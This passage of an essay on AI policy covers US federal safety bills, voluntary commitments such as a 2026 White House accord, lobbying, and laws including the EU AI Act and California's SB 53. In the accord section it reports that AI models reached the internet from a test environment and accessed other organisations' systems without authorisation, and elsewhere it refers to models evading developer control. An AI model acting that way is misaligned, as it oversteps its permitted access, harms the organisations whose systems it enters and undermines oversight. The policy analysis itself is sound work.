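Trahan and Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It is close to the swap that Bullock had called a reasonable compromise. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk from frontier models. It would leave in place laws protecting minors, rules on how people use AI, and general laws such as negligence.

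The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers by revenue and by spending on AI over three years. A company with more than $50 million in revenue counts as large if it has spent at least $1 billion. This would cover some well-funded laboratories with few customers that the revenue test in the state laws excludes. Large developers would need a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to give a licensed assessor access to their records at any time.

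If an assessor found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for example because it was evading its developer's control, the assessor would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that ignored an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

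Developers have reasons to like the FRONTIER Act's procedure for emergency orders. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from everyone. Bullock notes that Anthropic had no due process. Under the Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders.

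A weakness is the standard assessors would apply, under which precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use this standard to defend a considerable chance of disaster, and the people at risk would have no say in the calculation.

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after that day.

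### September 2026

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI might destroy humanity. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that only one bill was thought to have a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz was writing it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the majority leader. Other members wanted to go further. Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Ro Khanna proposed a new agency and criminal penalties for companies.

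The Senate draft would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would have let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) recounts these terms from a Reuters report and adds that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. This draft, too, would have overridden state AI laws.

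| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What it would require of developers |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, for three years | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Similar duties, plus obedience to emergency orders |
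| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the exact scope unpublished | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks, and no release of blocked models |

House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the elections. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports this, as well as a post in which President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans urged House leaders in a letter to act at once. They wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills (quoted in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026). The Speaker could have given those bills the floor time they needed.

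That left unanimous consent in the Senate. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require AI systems to have a "kill switch" controlled by the companies themselves. According to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he thought anything more ambitious was impossible before the elections. His request failed, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected because he wanted a better understanding of AI regulation first. Bolt (2026) agreed with Paul in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

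By 29 September the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled too. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that he was frustrated and any markup would have to wait until after the election. The same day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his bill for mandatory safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. He was still negotiating a rival bill, so his objection doesn't prove that he opposed every AI safety law. Two other Warner bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate that week. Also on 29 September, President Trump and leading developers signed voluntary commitments.

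Bills on children's safety had got further, but none had reached a final vote. In the spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which covers age checks for chatbots. Senate leaders had still not scheduled a vote in early May, according to PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026). Cruz's Commerce Committee also sent the Senate the CHATBOT Act, another bill on children and chatbots (*Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*).

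### The proposals of November 2026

Two more proposals, Trahan's revisions and an outline for a SAFE AI Act, came out after the elections. Neither had become law by early December, and with only weeks left in the session, their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress.

A third proposal would change who handles AI in Congress. Sen. Ruben Gallego has urged Senate leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI that would begin work with the next Congress (*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had privately suggested something similar for the House. Such a committee could concentrate expertise that is now spread across several committees. But select committees often cannot send bills to the floor, and the chairs of the existing committees have little reason to give up that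 power.

### Lobbying and campaign money

In October 2017, lobbyists for Google and Amazon were in Washington warning against rules that could slow AI, as The Next Web's *US government is clueless about AI* (2017) reported. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations lobbying on AI in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025, when Anthropic spent a similar amount. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but disclosure forms don't show how much of that concerned AI. After the White House published its AI framework in March 2026, lobbyists turned their attention to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026).

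The sums raised for election campaigns are larger. Leading the Future, a group that opposes state-by-state regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two former members of Congress, one of them Carson, set up an opposing network called Public First with a goal of raising $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to part of it in February 2026. The opponents of regulation had more money, but both sides could threaten to run advertisements against a legislator.

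Some companies also ask for rules. CBS News reported that OpenAI's support for the audits in the FRONTIER Act was the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. But Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) observes that companies can propose sweeping policies, knowing they will probably fail, and still claim to have warned Washington. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's support is sincere. One indication would be whether it still supports a bill after the preemption clause is removed.

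Economists have long worried about regulatory capture, in which regulated firms end up controlling the rules. In a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts worried about weak or missing rules as well as rules that favour large firms. The interviews are useful evidence of how companies might influence policy, but they cannot show that this influence changed a vote.

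A larger study of lobbying found that the side with more money did not reliably win. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed 98 issues in Washington for their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*. On most issues, policy had not changed after four years, and defending existing policy was much easier than changing it. AI fits this pattern well. Much of the industry wanted Congress to override state laws in 2025, and it lost despite its money. Opponents of a federal safety law had an easier task, because they only needed Congress to do nothing.

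### The argument from competition with China

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called ending state AI laws a matter of national security in 2025, and in September 2026 Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. The best version of their argument grants that advanced AI could escape human control or give one country a decisive military advantage. American law binds only companies within its reach. If it slows them down and Chinese developers continue, the dangerous system would still be built, but under a government that American voters cannot influence and that may take fewer precautions. The United States would also have less to offer in treaty negotiations. On this view, it matters more who builds AI first if AI is more dangerous, and a safety law could make the world less safe.

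The argument that a safety law would let other countries catch up is stronger the more the law slows developers down. If American laboratories were six months ahead and paused training for six months, they would lose their whole lead, so the argument is strong against a bill like Sanders's unless other countries pause too. With a compulsory 30-day review before each release, a laboratory could train its next model while it waited. The public would get every model a month late, but the delays would not add up, and the research lead might hardly shrink. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident takes even less time.

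Some safety requirements would help protect the US lead over China in AI. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require large developers to plan how to secure their model weights, which matters because a Chinese competitor that stole the weights would quickly catch up.

China also regulates AI. Since 2023, Chinese law has required providers of public chatbots to register them and pass a security assessment, although Trump wrote that President Xi had promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way. Those rules are mainly meant to control what chatbots tell people, so they are weak evidence that China would slow down to prevent a loss of control over AI. But they do show that a country can require checks before release and remain a serious competitor.

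The American government has not put the race with China first in other decisions. Three days before signing the order against state AI laws, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. In June 2026, officials forced the withdrawal of a leading American model. Each decision probably affected the race more than a yearly audit would.

The main weakness of the argument is that being first helps only if the winner can control what it builds. An American system that escapes control is no better than a Chinese one. A lead is valuable partly because it gives developers time to be careful, and a law could require them to use some of the time that way. Some companies may be careful without a law, but a company under pressure from its closest American rivals has a strong reason to use the time to move faster.

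### What best explains the record?

Fear of China and industry money probably made members of Congress more reluctant to regulate AI, but neither was enough to win a majority for the proposed ban on state AI laws. The ban failed even though Lutnick defended it on national security grounds, much of the industry wanted it, and it needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

Congressional procedure doesn't fully explain the lack of a general AI safety law. Under the same rules, Congress passed major bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns in 2021 and 2022. The filibuster and unanimous consent lead to a stalemate only when senators already disagree.

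For the comprehensive bills of 2025 and 2026, that disagreement was mainly about preemption of state laws. Republican negotiators were very unlikely to support a federal law without preemption, but including it would probably lose the support of many Democrats, safety groups and some Republicans. The history of privacy law supports this explanation. In July 2022 a House committee approved a national data privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. It never reached the floor, partly because Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected that it would weaken her state's protections. This was months before ChatGPT came out, and competition with China over AI had little to do with it.

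The dispute over preemption only partly explains why Congress has not passed a law. It was not yet the main dispute in 2023 and 2024, when Senate leaders held forums instead of writing a bill. When Paul stopped Kennedy's kill switch proposal, he was not trying to protect state laws. In September 2026, the simplest explanation for the House's inaction was that its Speaker did not want to act. The narrower preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act also suggests that negotiators can settle much of the dispute over state laws if they have time and a reason to act quickly.

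The next Congress will test this explanation, because Democrats will decide which bills get a vote in both chambers. The leaders of 2026 were a bigger obstacle than preemption if frontier bills now reach a vote and pass, but a smaller one if the bills stall again over California's law. A bill that passes both chambers will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each to override his veto.

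## What have voluntary commitments achieved in place of law?

Speed is one of the main attractions of soft law. Seventeen days after Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in September 2026, he and five other executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, took more than three years to go from proposal to publication.

Soft law is also easy to revise. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and reached version 3 in February 2026 without legislative approval. Soft law doesn't need a majority either, only willing signatories. That matters most between countries, because no legislature can bind both American and Chinese companies. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), for example, the signatories agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks of frontier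 models alone.

### From principles to thresholds

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers at Asilomar, California, and published 23 principles that each had the support of at least 90% of the participants. One was that development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but its resolution imposed no duties on anyone. A laboratory could sincerely support every principle without changing what it did, and an outsider would have struggled to show that it had broken one.

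The pledges the White House obtained in July 2023 were more specific. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments, such as testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The pledges were to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

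In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to name the thresholds at which it considered a risk intolerable, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them, and to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The promise not to develop or deploy such models went well beyond the pledges of 2023, but each company set its own thresholds. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

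A good framework sets a precaution for each danger. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can guide a biology student through making a known virus. The framework should specify how the company will test for that ability and how reliably its filters must block such requests. If the filters fall short, the company should pause. An outsider who knows the test result and the filters' block rate can check whether the company kept its commitment, which nobody could do with the Asilomar principles.

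### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
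2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House lists under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 pledges, did not sign. The clause about hacking followed several embarrassing disclosures, including Anthropic's report of four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

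The accord is the first of these pledges to make monitoring a model's alignment a central duty, so it comes closer to addressing the most serious warnings. But none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. The accord is vaguer on this point than the Seoul commitments of two years earlier, although it is more precise about who inside the company should check what.

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The target for the board committees is softer, since the companies "will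 aim" to have them meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord states no consequence for a signatory that fails to hire an auditor by 31 December, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. No agency can fine a company for breaking the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a company that broke it would get some bad publicity. A signatory could also hire an auditor on time and learn very little, because Stan found no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board, so the public may never learn what the auditors found.

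### A voluntary review that may not be voluntary

The administration runs a second scheme, under the executive order of June 2026, that lets developers show the government their most capable cyber models before release. The White House said it was not overseeing all new models and called that level of control "government overreach", according to Fortune (2026). In August, Fortune (2026) reported that officials from several agencies would run the review, which could last up to 30 days. The review appeared to leave out open-weight models, according to the same report, so it would exempt the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

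The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this is effectively a licensing regime, which Trump has imposed in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. A developer might well hesitate to decline an invitation from an administration that had already forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. If the think tank is right, the scheme has some of the force of law without published standards or a right of appeal. It may still catch dangerous models, but a company can't know in advance what it has to prove, and the next president could end the scheme immediately.

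### Did companies keep the promises of 2023?

The most thorough check of the 2023 pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements.

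The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had joined a year late, came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17% and eleven companies scoring zero.

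These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. A company with excellent security might sensibly keep quiet about it, so a zero for protecting model weights is hard to interpret. The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) is more worrying, because such a scheme only works if people know about it. Other scores are too high, such as the 92% average for labelling AI-made sound and images, because half the companies made no such models and had nothing to label.

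It is even harder to tell whether the pledges changed anything. The law firm Slaughter and May said when the pledges came out that the companies would have tested their models anyway. Every company in the study got credit for reporting its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, but this probably reflects the kind of company that signs early. The study did not compare signatories with companies that signed nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it without the pledge.

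### How much do the safety frameworks promise?

A company can easily keep all its promises if it promises little, so Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after Seoul against 65 criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more points for firm commitments ("we will") than for tentative ones ("we may consider").

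The median score was 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, 8%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, while the oldest AI framework was barely two years old. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting precautions that at least one competitor already had.

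The frameworks are especially weak on the risk of losing control of AI. Most companies describe research they hope to do instead of measures they would take. Cohere leaves out the risk of models acting or replicating on their own because it considers studies of that risk too immature. Almost no company commits to looking for kinds of danger that nobody has identified yet. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The second layer of the 2026 accord could help fill that gap for the companies that signed it.

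As with the White House study, a high score does not prove that a company is safe, because a company earns points for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it covers a wider range of conduct. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The team disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check them. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the team examined.

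An outside review of a company's internal practices would reveal more than either kind of scorecard. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and that Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

### Missed and rewritten promises

Some breaches are clear from public information. When the French summit opened in February 2025, most of the 16 original Seoul signatories had failed to meet at least part of their commitment, according to The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Eight had not, and none of them was penalized. The eight included Mistral, the leading French developer, and, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), all three Chinese signatories.

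xAI did publish a framework, in which it promised to share the results of its safety tests. It then released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. An earlier draft of the framework had also contained specific thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final version, which came out in August, no longer had them. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why xAI removed them, and a draft is not a promise. But the episode shows how little stands in the way of a company that wants to move its own limit after a model has passed it.

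A company can also reserve the right to relax its standards later. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. The clause makes some sense, because one company's restraint prevents less harm if an equally dangerous system is already available elsewhere. But if every company adopted such a clause, the least careful developer could set the standard for all of them.

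### When is a false promise illegal?

Nobody can sue a company just for breaking the accord, but lying about safety can violate older laws. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC generally has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had falsely promised users their messages would disappear.

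Four days after the White House announced the 2023 pledges, a law firm argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the FTC could enforce them by treating violations as deception. The argument is strongest for statements of fact. A company deceives hospitals if it tells them that an independent auditor has checked its model when none has. If it sincerely promised to pause at some threshold and later changed its mind, it has broken its promise but has not necessarily lied. Its legal position would be much weaker if it kept advertising the promise after dropping it.

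The FTC also has to be willing to bring the case. Holland & Knight (2026) found in August that the agency had cut back on cases about what AI products can do, but still pursued companies for false claims about those products. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the FTC when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

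Securities law protects investors in a similar way. In January 2019 a dam at an iron mine in Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The owner, Vale, had assured investors that all its dams were certified stable. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, alleged that Vale knew the dam fell short of international safety standards, and in 2023 Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the case. An AI company that told shareholders its models had passed an audit they had failed would risk the same kind of case.

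The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors who lose money because of an important falsehood in the offering documents can recover it from the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. This may be one reason why Anthropic's prospectus, which leaked in September 2026, openly warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

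These laws can penalize companies for lying but do not require them to promise anything. A company that says "we may consider pausing" is safer in court than one that says "we will pause", so the threat of liability can push companies towards the vague language that earned low scores from Stelling and colleagues. Enforcement also tends to come late, as in the Brumadinho case, which began three years after the dam broke.

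### Do pledges lead to law or replace it?

Defenders of soft law see pledges as a trial run for legislation. One company writes a safety framework and learns which tests are useful, its competitors copy them, and legislators can then require what they know is possible. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for American industry, adds that regulators and courts often use voluntary standards as reference points. There is good evidence for the trial-run claim. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, and both California and the EU later built frameworks into their rules. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which makes the company's promise legally binding.

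In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. People who distrust regulation value a path to self-regulation whether or not a law follows.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US communications regulator under President Obama, disagrees. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Critics also worry that a pledge reduces pressure for a law, because officials can point to it and say they have dealt with the problem. Amodei called the accord only "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a claim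 that the job was done.

There are weak points in both the argument that voluntary commitments lead to law and the argument that they displace it. California's legislators might have written much the same law without the Seoul summit, since some companies already had frameworks by then. Trump opposed new AI rules before he signed the accord, so it can't be the reason he opposes them. The stalled Senate talks don't prove that commitments displaced law either, because the senators had been disagreeing about other things for weeks.

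The next Congress could provide better evidence. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. If a bill requires exactly the four layers, a signatory that has already hired its auditor and set up its committee has little to lose by supporting it, and would gain a rule that binds its competitors. If the signatories back such a bill, the defenders' account will look much more convincing. If they lobby against it, or if members who wanted a law in September now cite the accord as a reason to wait, the critics will have the better case. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests combining the two approaches. It recommends that the G7 accept AI executives' offer to share the job of setting standards with governments, provided that civil society also takes part and the results are enforceable.

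The chemical industry offers some evidence on whether pledges without penalties make companies safer. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. In a study published in 2000, the economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox found no sign that joining had made firms clean up faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. At the time, the scheme had no real sanctions for members that ignored it. The researchers could compare the two groups because a 1986 law required members and non-members alike to report their factories' toxic releases. Nobody can yet make the same comparison for AI developers, because most of what outsiders know about their safety work is what the companies have chosen to publish.

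## Where is AI bound by law today, and what does it leave out?

By December 2026, a few laws required AI developers to provide some of the information they had previously disclosed only by choice. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already applied, and New York's RAISE Act was due to follow on 1 January 2027. China and South Korea also had binding rules on AI, and Illinois had passed a law on frontier developers in July.

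### The EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act concerns how people use AI, and its requirements get stricter as the use gets riskier. The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems and lighter disclosure requirements for chatbots and deepfakes. It sets almost no requirements for spam filters.

High-risk systems include AI that keeps products such as lifts and toys safe, and AI for a list of sensitive uses. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated copy of the Act, includes filtering job applications, assessing borrowers, managing water supplies and sorting patients in emergency care among these uses. A hospital triage program that rated a heart attack as non-urgent would therefore be high-risk in Europe. Before selling it, the maker would have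 to manage its risks, keep technical records, make sure people could oversee it, and show that it met the Act's requirements.

The chapter on general-purpose models instead places duties on whoever makes the model, regardless of how customers use it. Every provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test it adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. That provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will.

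The articles that set these duties don't mention loss of control. It appears by name in the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code is not binding, but a company that doesn't sign it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the legal duties.

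A provider of a general-purpose model faces a fine of up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay €600 million. The limit for banned practices is 7% or €35 million. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market.

There is little enforcement of the EU's AI Act to judge yet. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into the use of the chatbot Grok to digitally undress people in photographs, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms.

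### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying them, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

The official reasons, given in the opening recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are that technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late, which made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected. These are real problems, since a small company that has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means may spend a lot of money on the wrong tests. But the EU's own member governments were responsible for setting up the authorities, and their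 lateness became a reason to excuse companies.

The delay also extends past the new dates for systems already on sale. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling the same design after the December deadline without meeting the high-risk duties, until it changes the design significantly. That gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

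Other changes are smaller. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but must take measures to support that understanding. Machinery moved to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission also lost its power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. That power might have brought parts of the code on loss of control closer to law.

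The amendment did not suspend the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out. Job applicants, borrowers and patients lost the most from the postponement, which did much less to weaken Europe's protection against losing control of a frontier model.

### SB 1047

California nearly enacted a much stricter law in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with some expensive modifications of those models. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

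Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before using the model for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally beyond training and evaluation. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

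The bill also called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. According to the California Legislature's summary, a consortium would design the cluster, and a board would have to approve certain regulations before they took effect.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He asked for more evidence and objected to the bill's focus on the largest models, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the law could therefore give the public a false sense of security. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he also said the bill would apply stringent standards based on size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

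His point about smaller models is correct, but it is a reason to extend the law to them rather than exempt the largest models. His point about settings is reasonable for harms that depend on where someone uses the model, such as a biased loan decision, but weaker for misalignment, which a model carries into every setting.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom's working group wrote its report on frontier AI, and Wiener built the main recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, in July 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The California Assembly's analysis called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

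SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also applies regardless of the setting in which a model is used, so Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 apply to SB 53 too. The best defence of his change of mind is that a crude threshold does less harm when the duties it triggers are mild. A company covered by mistake has to publish some documents but doesn't have to hold back a harmless model.

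The law has applied since 1 January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It may not make materially false statements about any of this, although a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt.

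Under these rules, a company could still have dropped a safety threshold after a model exceeded it, but it would have had to say so and give a reason.

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, along with its shutdown requirement, mandatory audits and duties on computing clusters. Developers now have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, up from 72 hours under SB 1047, but only 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. SB 53 kept the plan for CalCompute, subject to funding from the legislature.

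The maximum penalties also fell. Under SB 1047, a violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

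In AGORA's copy of the act, frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models. But the clause on civil penalties names only large frontier developers, so the act provides no fine for a smaller one that ignores these duties.

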